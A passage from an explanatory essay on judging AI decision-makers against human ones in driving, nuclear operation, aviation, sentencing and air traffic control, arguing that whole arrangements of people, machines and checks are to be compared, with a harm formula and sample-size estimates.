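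A robotaxi company can start with a few cars in one city, learn from minor crashes and stop if they become too frequent. Reactor operators have few accidents to learn from, and the first serious one could be a catastrophe. RAND's model depends on cars improving with use, but an AI operator might run a plant for ten years without an accident and learn almost nothing about handling a broken cooling pipe. Simulators can provide that practice, as long as they reproduce the important kinds of accident.

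The two cases also differ in what the machine replaces. Most cars have one driver and no second check, so a machine that beats the average driver nearly beats the whole existing system. A reactor operator works with procedures, colleagues and automatic protection, so an AI that beat the average operator might still do much worse than the operator and those safeguards together.

Small aircraft, which crash far more often than airliners, fall between these extremes. The Air Current accepts that autonomy seems to promise more there, but argues that pilots of small aircraft have much weaker support than airline crews. Its example is the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant, whose pilot flew into cloud and became disoriented. Pilotless aircraft would need better low-level routes and traffic control to operate efficiently, and those improvements would make piloted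 flights safer too. A fair test would compare pilotless aircraft with piloted aircraft that had the same support.

Courts differ from aviation and nuclear power. If a model could keep thousands of people out of jail without increasing crime, each year of delay in using it would harm those people. But nobody can count the errors in the length of a sentence, so "fewer errors than the average judge" has no clear meaning in sentencing.

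### Comparing whole arrangements

Anyone deciding whether to install an AI needs to compare all the safeguards against harmful mistakes that would be in place afterwards with all those in place now. Even Waymo's driverless taxis rely on people, since remote staff advise the cars and engineers test each software release before it goes on the road. The company's crash figures reflect the combined effect of the software, the remote staff and the testing, so another company could not expect the same results from similar software without remote staff.

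For any arrangement, the expected harm from *N* decisions can be written as a sum over the different kinds of error:

*H* = *N* × Σ *d* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + *s*]

For each kind of error, *d* is the harm it does, *e* is how often the person or machine making the decision commits it, *c* is the share that later checks catch, and *s* is how often a check introduces it into a correct decision. The "better than the average human" test compares only *e*, and usually counts all kinds of error together. The other three terms can easily reverse the result, as they did in the million decisions.

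The sum is still an average, so it does not show whether errors tend to occur together. Two arrangements can have the same *H* even if one has errors spread over the year and the other has them all in one afternoon, too many for the available staff to handle at once. Testers should therefore also report how often several errors occur together and whether a single fault could affect every installation.

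Testing whole arrangements requires a larger sample of decisions, which helps to explain why people so often settle for the simpler comparison. In the example, testers would need about 3,000 decisions from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI (0.4% wrong) beats unchecked people (1%). They would need about 61,000 to detect that the AI with a check (0.02%) beats people with a check (0.05%), and nearly nine million to compare the rates of disastrous errors (two per million and 0.5 per million).

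Kulveit and colleagues suggest spending the testing budget in stages. Developers would first screen the AI alone with cheap tests, then use simulated users to improve how people and the AI work together, and finally test with real people before the system goes into use. The researchers warn that simulated users probably understate fatigue and cognitive biases. Those might lower the catch rate from 95% to 80%, so the tests with real people matter most for a safety-critical system.

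An air traffic authority could run such a test in simulators. Some teams of controllers would use their present equipment and others would use an AI that proposes headings. Both would handle the same traffic, with planted storms and radar faults, and some of the AI's proposals would be deliberately bad. The test should last for weeks, because controllers who check the proposals carefully on the first day may have stopped by the twentieth. In a third group of simulations, the AI could separate the traffic without a controller, while the conflict alarm, the pilots and TCAS stay in place. If that arrangement left fewer severe errors than the other two, and a single fault could not disable it everywhere at once, safety would no longer be a reason to keep the controller.
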